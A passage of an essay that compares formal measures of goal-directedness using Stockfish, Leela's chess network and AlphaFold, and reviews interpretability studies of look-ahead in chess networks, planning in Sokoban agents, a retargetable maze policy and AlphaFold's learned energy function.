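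The formula also gives an odd result for a deterministic engine. Under controlled conditions, Stockfish's own code and weights are a device hypothesis that predicts every move exactly. Suppose they take up 100 million bytes, or 800 million bits, and that "it plays to win" leaves 1.6 bits of uncertainty about each move, as in the calculation for Dennett's test. The agent hypothesis will be well ahead after a few games, but its lead shrinks by 1.6 bits with every move, so the device hypothesis overtakes it after 500 million moves, or 12.5 million games. An agent hypothesis could avoid this only with a utility function that rewards exactly the moves Stockfish plays. The observer would have to change the verdict from "agent" to "device" although nothing about Stockfish had changed, which makes the formula a strange test of whether an engine has a goal, even if it is a reasonable way to choose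 a prediction method.

Mentioning a goal saves no effort in describing AlphaFold, though it also has a long list of arbitrary-looking weights. "It returns the true structure" is as short as "it tries to return the true structure" and describes a mapping, so AlphaFold belongs with the thermostat. An observer who knows the true structure has nothing left to work out, whereas one who is told that a chess engine "plays to win" still has to work out the moves.

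### Whether the system would change its policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The paper criticises definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including the one by Orseau and colleagues, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water optimally, but it is not an agent under the paper's definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

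Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice became so bad that the mouse slipped three times out of four, these numbers would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change should aim left to end up on the right.

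To make this formal, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a companion called a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary one depends on its causes. If *D* is the mouse's choice and *X* its final position, then *D̃* is the mouse's decision rule and *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice. Somewhat simplified, the test is whether there are two settings *a* and *b* for which

$$\tilde D\ \text{under}\ do(\tilde X=a)\;\neq\;\tilde D\ \text{under}\ do(\tilde X=b)$$

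where *do* means that an experimenter imposes the setting and the mouse has a chance to find out about it. The test also has to show that the decision rule responds to how utility depends on the outcome, such as where the cheese is likely to be.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on whether retraining is treated as a change to its policy. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the finished policy with its weights frozen. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process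 that creates them.

Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, was a loss for that player instead of a draw. Leela's policy network would return the same probabilities, because the rule is not part of its input. A new round of self-play under the new rule would produce a network that favored moves that stalemate its opponent. So the network and its training together are an agent by this definition, but the frozen network alone is not.

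Stockfish is harder to classify, because a programmer could change how its search scores stalemate without retraining anything. This edit could count as either giving the same engine new information about its world or building a different engine. The first reading seems better to the extent that the search stays the same and only its model of the game changes. On that reading, Stockfish is an agent and the frozen policy network is not. Butlin's account gives the reverse order because it requires the right kind of learning.

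Once trained, AlphaFold fails the test. If a laboratory's software began mirroring every predicted structure, AlphaFold would still return the same coordinates. But if DeepMind mirrored each output before measuring its error, training would adapt by producing a network that returned mirrored structures. So if we include the training process, AlphaFold passes the test just as Leela does.

The wider version of the definition counts too many things as goal-directed to be useful for comparing an engine with a predictor. Even a typewriter qualifies, because its designers would have built it differently if keys and ink had worked differently. The narrower version, which considers only the finished system, draws a more useful distinction, but applying it requires deciding what counts as informing a program of something.

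### Measuring goal-directedness in nats

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out another problem with this test. Nothing determines which variables are mechanisms, so one can draw the same mouse example with or without them, and the test finds an agent in only one of the drawings. They propose a measure that does not need mechanisms and gives a number instead of a yes or no. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

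$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy and *U* is the utility function we suspect it of pursuing. The sum covers each decision *D*, where Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available at the time and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The set Π<sub>*U*</sub> contains the most random policy for each achievable level of success at *U*. The formula takes the policy in this set that best predicts the system's decisions and measures how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does.

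Chess makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a position has 30 legal moves, of which one wins and 29 lose. The imaginary policies play the winning move with some probability *q* and divide the rest equally among the losing moves. If the engine plays the winning move with probability *p*, the best prediction sets *q* equal to *p*, and the score is

$$p\,\ln(30p)+(1-p)\ln\frac{30(1-p)}{29}$$

For an engine that finds the win 80% of the time, this is 2.542 − 0.315, or about 2.23 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

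| What the engine does | Score towards winning |
|---|---|
| Always plays the only winning move | ln 30 ≈ 3.40 |
| Plays it 80% of the time | 2.23 |
| Plays at random | 0 |
| Never plays it | ln(30/29) ≈ 0.03 |
| Always plays one of ten winning moves | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Always plays the only losing move, when the other 29 win | ln 30 ≈ 3.40 |

The score of 2.23 does not depend on how the engine divides the remaining 20% among the losing moves, because those moves all have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues intend the surprising result in the last row, because an engine that always finds the one losing move is no more likely to do so by accident than one that always finds the one winning move. They note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

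Winning also scores lower when it is easy, as the row with ten winning moves shows. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world where a simulated agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 nats. When they instead used whichever utility function best fitted the policy, the score stayed above 30. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the three-square goal did.

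Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem that we cannot tell how finely to specify a goal, and the same comparison can help with it. If an engine has ten winning moves and always picks the one that mates soonest, it scores 1.10 for "win" and 3.40 for "win as quickly as possible". The evidence therefore favours the second goal, though two goals would still tie if the same move were always best for both.

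Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise MEG using invented cases where every action leads to the same result, such as a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are then the same, and they say that the verdict depends on how we model the situation. But the formula gives zero however we draw the diagram, because if nothing the system does can change its expected utility, the only imaginary policy left is the uniform one. Chess has positions like this, in which every move loses. A zero there means that the position provides no evidence about whether the engine wants to win, not that the engine has stopped trying.

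Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about interaction is more serious. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, but real agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling two agents who reason about each other quickly becomes intractable. For chess we can avoid this by measuring the engine's score against a particular opponent, but the score then depends on the opponent. Against a beginner, perhaps 20 of the 30 moves would still win, and an engine that always played one of them would score only ln 1.5, or 0.41. The engine's goal of winning is no weaker against a beginner, so MEG measures the strength of the evidence for a goal rather than the strength of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about their measure.

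MEG depends only on behaviour, so Leela's policy network would score as high as Stockfish wherever it played the same moves, and a tablebase would get the maximum score in the endings it covers. The score from a single position can be very misleading, though. In the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, Leela's network gave the winning check a probability of 7.4%. If this was the only winning move out of 30, and the network chose moves with the probabilities it assigned, it would score about 0.02 towards winning. This is close to the score for random play, even though the network is stronger than nearly all human players. The low score reflects its failure to understand the position. A later method, developed for language models, first estimates what a system can do and then measures how much of that ability it uses.

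An exact calculation is not feasible for whole games. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running many policies in the environment, and they tested the measure only in small worlds. They also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations, because the measure covers only the situations a system encounters.

### Whether AlphaFold pursues accuracy

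AlphaFold would score very high on MEG if we chose accuracy as the utility function. MEG requires a finite number of options, so suppose each amino acid has 100 possible placements and only one is right. For a protein of 300 amino acids, a perfect prediction scores 300 × ln 100, or about 1,380 nats. An engine that plays 40 moves, each the only winning one out of 30, scores 40 × ln 30, or about 136 nats. The possible score grows with the number of options, so comparisons between different tasks mean very little, and these scores don't show that AlphaFold wants accuracy ten times as much as Stockfish wants to win.

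AlphaFold's high score doesn't necessarily refute the measure, since its task has the same structure as the simplest example that MacDermott and colleagues use. In that example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to the left or right, moves one way, and succeeds if its direction matches the cheese's location. AlphaFold receives information about a structure, returns coordinates, and succeeds if they match the structure. If the mouse is goal-directed because it reliably gets the match right, AlphaFold is too. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly include prediction and classification in their framework, so this result isn't an accident.

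It seems better to accept the score and conclude that prediction is a thin kind of goal pursuit, because accuracy compares AlphaFold's output with a fact that the output cannot change. MacDermott and colleagues call a very similar case uninformative, giving the example of a language model and the text it produces. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score towards its own outputs if we allow enough utility functions, which is the triviality problem again. Accuracy is a better measure than that, since it depends on the real protein and AlphaFold could get it wrong, but it still concerns nothing that happens after the output.

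AlphaFold scores zero for goal-directedness towards a protein's actual shape. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence, and AlphaFold's predictions do not affect how the protein folds.

AlphaFold's predictions can influence whether a drug succeeds, through the chemists who use them. Accurate structures presumably help chemists find drugs, so the hypothesis that AlphaFold is trying to help find drugs would predict its outputs quite well, and its score for that goal might be high. To separate this goal from accuracy, suppose that a slightly wrong structure would lead the chemists to a better drug. AlphaFold would still return the most accurate structure it could, because nothing in its calculation depends on what the chemists do next.

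Conflicts of this kind are common in chess. The hypothesis that Stockfish tries to keep its pieces predicts many of its moves, but fails when the engine's search finds that giving up its queen leads to mate. In those positions, Stockfish's moves follow the later outcome over the immediate one. This is the best reason for treating its goal as thicker than AlphaFold's, but it depends on choosing test positions where the two outcomes conflict, which the MEG formula does not itself require. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose combining their measure with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, to distinguish true goals from ones that only fit the situations observed so far.

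They also prove a theorem about goals at different distances. If a system's decisions *D* can affect a later outcome *T* only through some earlier outcome *S*, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

In their words, a system that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. The converse does not hold. So a very high score towards the structure that AlphaFold returns gives us no reason to expect a high score towards anything later.

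### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to name a goal. They imagine two ways to produce a policy in a given environment. One picks a policy completely at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π<sub>0</sub> is how much more likely the second method is to produce it:

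$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}$$

They also use a variant with sparse rewards, in which only a few states or transitions carry a substantial reward, so doing well requires looking several steps ahead. Chess is a natural example, since AlphaZero's reward comes only at the end of the game.

Under this definition, AlphaFold's *G* is exactly 1. Its predictions are separate decisions, so if we assign rewards to outputs at random, every output is equally likely to be the best one. Choosing a random reward and optimising for it therefore gives the same distribution of policies as choosing a policy at random. *G* is also 1 with sparse rewards. A predictor that gets every structure wrong has the same score, because the definition treats accuracy as just one of the possible rewards.

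In chess the two methods differ, because a move affects which positions can arise later. A player who gets mated in four moves can reach very few positions, so that way of playing is optimal for few reward functions. Stockfish would presumably get a ratio well above 1, as would a search-free network that chose the same moves. Of the definitions here, this one separates the engine from the predictor most clearly. It does so on the same grounds as Butlin's definition, which requires sensitivity to what an action makes possible later.

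Nobody can compute the ratio for chess directly, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate it. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, solved half of them to get optimal policies and used random policies for the other half. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, and the next was how many other states it could reach. Policies that stayed in the same state tended to be random. Chess doesn't allow a player to pass, so the most useful clue would not exist there.

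They also tried the idea on a language model, comparing versions that learned from every word of a text with versions that learned from only one word. Their classifier could tell the two apart on new data, but learning from fewer words probably doesn't make a model more goal-directed. The experiment shows only that a network's internal activity contains traces of how it was trained.

### Tests that look for a stored goal

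*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a more recent forum post, also proposes a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. It judges systems by how well they tend to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which are useful for many different ends. Stockfish would score well on the board, because extra pieces and a safe king help with most aims a player might have, but it would score zero off the board, because it never tries to obtain more memory or processing time. AlphaFold would score zero in every setting. The measure ranks these systems sensibly, but it would miss a system that pursued one narrow goal by narrow means.

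*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes using interventions instead of relying on behaviour to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The framework is meant to cover everything from simple physical systems to organisms and language models.

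Stockfish stores such information in the scores that its search compares, but does nothing to stabilise it. If a programmer reversed the scores, nothing in the program would restore the old ones. Whether Stockfish meets the definition depends on how much weight we give to stabilising. A person might notice and object if someone tampered with their desires. A thermostat does nothing to restore its old setting when its owner turns the dial, yet many people say it has a target temperature.

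The same intervention cannot be done on AlphaFold, because the error function used to train it is not part of the program that people run. Similarly, nobody wrote code that makes Leela's policy network prefer winning, so an experimenter would have to find out what the network computes when it chooses a move before they could reverse its goal.

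## What has been found inside chess-playing networks

Leela's policy network plays strong chess without a search program around it, and nobody programmed how it chooses its moves. It might work out future moves inside its layers, or it might apply a huge number of pattern rules learned in training, such as "put the knight where it attacks two pieces at once". Both could be partly true. Soares's behavioural definition of wanting applies either way, but the method the network uses affects how we should expect it to play in unfamiliar positions, where working out consequences should still help and a pattern rule may not apply.

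### A future move inside a single pass

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in positions where pattern rules were least likely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded any in which a tiny chess network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong or in which the opponent's best reply was not fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while it is still computing the knight move.

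The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and updates these lists in every layer. Its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares they involve.

They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy, for example one with an extra pawn that spoils the winning move. Then they ran it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the replaced numbers contained something the network needed. To keep the alterations subtle, the researchers chose ones that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected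 the tiny network's output.

They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability *p* is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move after the reply (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move because those matter for obvious reasons. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

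Information about the future move also has to reach the present one. In a chess transformer, components called attention heads move information between squares. In one head in layer 12, Jenner and colleagues cut the single connection that carries information from the future landing square to the present one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

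They also found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the square where it would later land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network apparently uses such heads to work out what a piece would do after it arrived.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. It identified the future landing square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but the patching results make that unlikely here.

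This is good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the researchers had selected them for difficulty, keeping about one in forty of the original collection. Sacrifices were also overrepresented. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. In the remaining 17%, most of the effects were weaker, and cutting the one connection in the layer 12 head did less than cutting all the others. Some of the findings may therefore be specific to how the network handles sacrifices. The researchers also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

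The version they studied had learned by imitating searches that an earlier Leela network guided. Butlin holds that a copy made by supervised learning is not an agent, so he would probably deny that this network is one, whatever anyone finds inside it. The result may lead others to doubt his account, since look-ahead seems more relevant to agency than the training method.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

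The same network seems to represent moves further ahead than that. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used puzzles with solutions of up to seven half-moves, grouped by which moves land on the same square. In most groups of puzzles with five-half-move solutions, patching the landing square of the fifth half-move affected the network's choice. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move, accuracy was low but still better than on a random network.

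Cruz also tested 609 positions with two good lines of play, where the network gave the first move of each line a probability of around one half. Patching the landing square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if a promising continuation counts in favour of the move that leads to it, and it suggests that the network evaluates at least two lines at once.

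However, the process does not look much like minimax, which depends on finding the opponent's best reply. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the other moves, patching that square had little effect, although probes could recover some information about the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter much. They also point out that making the network overlook a strong reply would not make the first move seem worse.

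The layer 12 head responded to certain patterns of landing squares wherever they came in the sequence, and was more important when the sequence ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more active in sequences without a mate. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Applying pattern rules and looking ahead may not be so different. "Prefer a sacrifice if it lets a rook give mate on the open file" is a pattern rule, but it is also about the future. A network with thousands of such rules, each feeding into the next, would be looking ahead in a meaningful sense. It would do so less reliably than Stockfish, because Stockfish applies the same procedure to every position.

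### A missed mate in one

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a newer Leela network gives another move a higher probability than immediate checkmate. White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 with mate, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%.

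To find out why, Lin and colleagues approximated the network's layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to chess ideas, such as "an enemy rook defends this square along the rank". The researchers could weaken or strengthen a feature and see which moves became more or less probable.

The network correctly represented that Black's rook on f7 did not defend h7. When the researchers copied the feature for a rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could recapture. The error came from White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate.

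| White's move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn present, but its detector switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations. Alternatively, it may have no particular preference for a quick win, since AlphaZero's training scores every win as +1, however long it takes. If all three captures win, the network may be nearly indifferent between them, and removing the pawn may make the slower ones too risky by exposing White's king. But the policy learns from the moves that a search favours, and a search would probably concentrate on an immediate mate, so a mistake seems more likely than indifference.

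A program that first checked every move for a win could not make this mistake. Stockfish would find the mate by searching a single half-move ahead. The example therefore counts against the idea that the network's choices all come from one procedure that looks for winning outcomes and selects them. But a player can want to win and still overlook a mate, and this is only one position, which Lin and colleagues chose as an illustration.

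They also measured how much the network's calculations for different moves have in common. For each of its two highest-rated moves in a position, they listed the hundred most influential features. On average, the features on both lists made up 7% of all the features listed, and 1.6% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square, so the separation is partly due to different moves involving different parts of the board. Even so, Stockfish scores every line with the same evaluation function, while this network seems to use largely separate features to assess each move. That makes it harder to identify one place where a preference for winning might be stored.

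### What changes when the same network plays better

A chess network can play better without looking further ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that learned to imitate human players. It takes a rating as an input, so it can play like a beginner or a strong amateur with the same weights. At every hundredth rating point from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. Litman then calculated the average depth of these effects in the network's eight layers.

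For forks that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper at every step, by a total of 0.52 to 0.88 layers depending on the piece. Litman compares this with evidence that expert human players plan further ahead, but a layer is a stage of calculation, not a move in the game.

If the extra skill came from looking further ahead, the shift should presumably be larger for longer checkmates. Compared with the best alternative move in the same position, the solution moved 0.15 layers deeper for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. Even blunders moved deeper, although the network became less likely to play them.

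The differences in individual heads across ratings look more like the addition of specialised pattern detectors than searching further ahead, though Litman didn't test for look-ahead directly. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, two later heads became four to eight times as influential, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them follows the geometry of knight moves and seems to pick out squares from which a knight could attack two pieces.

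Maia-3 also shows the risk of inferring a goal from good play. It was trained to match human players' moves, whether or not those players won. At a high rating, it would often beat weaker opponents even when they resisted in different ways. It would therefore want to win in Soares's sense, although it learned to win by predicting people who wanted to win.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning inside a learned network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks studied learned by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the game. They process each position several times before moving and keep some activations from one move to the next.

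*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. A system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The researchers studied a network that pushed boxes onto targets, and their probes could read which way it would next push a box from each square. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. As the network processed a position, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some cases the network abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. The researchers could also steer the network by changing the stored routes. These findings meet all three conditions, although the evidence for evaluation came mostly from examples.

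Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements fifty steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in a circle early in a puzzle, even though every step carried a small penalty, and its plan improved faster than usual during these walks. When the researchers let it process the opening position six extra times, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had evidently learned in training to delay moving until it had a better plan.

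Their paper distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. They looked for a number representing how good each plan was and did not find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, explains how the plans form. The researchers read the plan from certain grids of activations that match the board. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means the network will push a box on that square to the right. The network's weights extend a route square by square. An obstacle produces a negative number, which can spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers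 wiped the contents of the grids that carry the plan, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other grids.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a real mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the numbers along a route also act as a value function, because they determine which route the network takes. This value function differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the numbers do not reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

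The claim that the network contains a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if a mesa-optimizer only has to build plans that end at a target and act on the strongest. But the same number both records a step of the plan and determines how strongly the network favours it. Changing that number would also change the plan, so it is not a separate goal that a planning procedure uses.

### Look-ahead and a stored goal

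A network can represent future moves without representing winning as a goal, just as a commentator can predict that White will play a rook to h4 without caring who wins. The patching results show that Leela's network uses the future rook move when it chooses the knight move, but not that it chooses the knight move *because* the rook move wins. Training may have linked that kind of continuation directly to a high score for the first move, with no separate step in which the network compares the result with a goal.

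Stockfish's search is separate from its evaluation function and works with whatever scores that function supplies. When the developers introduced a neural network for evaluation in 2020, they kept the alpha-beta search. Reversing the scores, including those for checkmate, would make the same search look for moves that lose the game. Finding a part like the evaluation function inside a learned network would be much stronger evidence of a stored goal than finding a representation of a future move.

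Leela's network does contain information about winning. It outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss as well as the policy, and computes both from the same main layers. Lin and colleagues found two features late in the network that are related to this forecast. The predicted result is usually very good when one is active and very bad when the other is. But forecasting a result is not the same as preferring it. In their study of the missed mate, Lin and colleagues changed features for pieces, threats and defence, not these forecasts. A direct test would reverse the forecasts inside the network. If Leela then lost as skilfully as it normally wins, the forecasts would be working much like Stockfish's evaluation, but not if its play simply became incoherent.

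A surrounding program can also try every legal move, use the network to forecast the outcome from each resulting position, and play the move with the best forecast. Jenner and colleagues note that this produces stronger play than the policy alone. It also creates a goal that is easy to reverse, because a programmer could have the program choose the move with the worst forecast instead. However, ordinary code outside the network would make that choice.

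The nearest thing to a replaceable goal in a learned network comes from a network that solves mazes rather than one that plays chess. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 grids of activations tracked the cheese. Changing one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 grids was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze, without retraining it.

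The control was only partial. It worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. But the numbers they changed encode where the cheese is, so the edit may have given the network a false belief about the cheese without changing its goal. The equivalent for Stockfish would be to change the stored position of the enemy king, which would alter the engine's moves but not its goal.

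None of these studies has found a part of a chess network that can be swapped as Stockfish's evaluation can. This is only weak evidence that no such part exists, because Jenner and colleagues and Cruz were looking for future moves, not for a preference between outcomes. There is also reason to think ordinary training wouldn't produce one, since a network that only learns to play for a win doesn't need to keep the goal separate from the ways of reaching it. Researchers could train a network on both ordinary chess and a version in which the checkmated player wins, with an input indicating which game it is playing. Training might then favor using the same look-ahead for both games and storing separately which result counts as a win.

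## What AlphaFold computes, and where a goal could be in it

AlphaFold returns one structure and stops, so if it pursues an outcome, it must do so while computing that structure. In a cell, a protein settles into a shape with low free energy, roughly the shape in which the chain and the surrounding water are most stable. AlphaFold might do something similar, by improving a rough guess until some internal score is as low as possible. It would then resemble Stockfish in one respect, because a score that favours some outcomes would determine its output. But training might also have produced a network that goes from the input to the answer without scoring anything.

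### A learned score for structures

Rosetta, an older program, searches for shapes with a low value of an energy function that scientists wrote by hand. Such a function is hard to get right, and even a perfect one would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function and avoids most of the search by using the alignment of related sequences to get near the right shape. The later stages of the network would then act as an "unrolled optimizer", each moving the shape a little toward the nearest energy minimum. They use "energy" more loosely than physicists do, for any function that has its optimum around the true structure and generally tracks how likely the sequence is to take a given shape.

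Their experiment separates recognising a good structure from finding one. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence with no alignment, together with a candidate structure called a decoy. The decoy went in as a template, an input that normally carries the known structures of related proteins. They blanked out its sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, so that it could not give away which amino acids it came from. AlphaFold then returned a structure of its own with its usual confidence estimates, and they scored the decoy as follows:

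$$\text{score}=\text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output})$$

The first two factors are AlphaFold's confidence in the local details and in the overall shape. The third is the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output, from 0 to 1. It corrects for the confidence applying to the output and not to the decoy. If both confidences are 0.9, a decoy that AlphaFold leaves almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.77, while one that it changes a lot, with a similarity of 0.4, scores 0.32.

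The test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put the decoys in the right order.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average similarity of the top-ranked decoy to the true structure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold score | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

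Without a decoy or an alignment, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average similarity of only 0.408 to the true structures, so it could evidently rank structures that it could not find on its own.

The decoy experiment is strong evidence that the network can distinguish good structures from bad ones, but weaker evidence that it searches for good ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict its own accuracy, so it could build a structure first and estimate its quality only afterwards. AlphaFold 2 feeds its predicted structure and working tables back into the network for the next round of refinement, but not its confidence scores. The learned energy would work like Stockfish's evaluation only if it influenced which structure the network builds, which the decoy experiment did not test.

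For AlphaFold 3 there is a more direct argument from the mathematics of diffusion models. Let *x* be an arrangement of atoms with random displacements of typical size σ. A network that removes this noise with the smallest possible average squared error returns

$$D(x)=x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x)$$

where *p*<sub>σ</sub>(*x*) is how probable the noisy arrangement is for the given input, judging by the training data. The correction points in the direction in which arrangements become more probable. If we call −log *p*<sub>σ</sub> an energy, AlphaFold 3 moves downhill on it to the extent that its training succeeded, although the program also adds fresh noise along the way. This energy is low for structures that resemble those in the training data, which are not necessarily the ones that physics favours. DeepMind did not train AlphaFold 2 in this way, so for that version the unrolled optimiser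 remains a hypothesis.

### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, so they can be used to test whether AlphaFold learned physics or remembers structures. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) examined 92 such proteins, with both folds of each probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. A system that had learned the energies of proteins should find both folds, but more than 280,000 predictions from several versions and methods captured both for only 32 of the proteins. The researchers then tried seven proteins with an alternative fold that was not in the training data. AlphaFold predicted that fold for only one of them in about 280,000 more attempts.

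They also used the decoy-ranking method to pick the more stable of a protein's two folds, and it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is harder than the original task because both candidates are real structures. An energy function can have minima in the right places but with the wrong relative depths. The result is therefore evidence against AlphaFold having learned an accurate physical energy function, but not against its having learned the looser kind that Roney and Ovchinnikov describe. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* similarly reports evidence of a learned energy function that probably resembles the natural one only near its minima.

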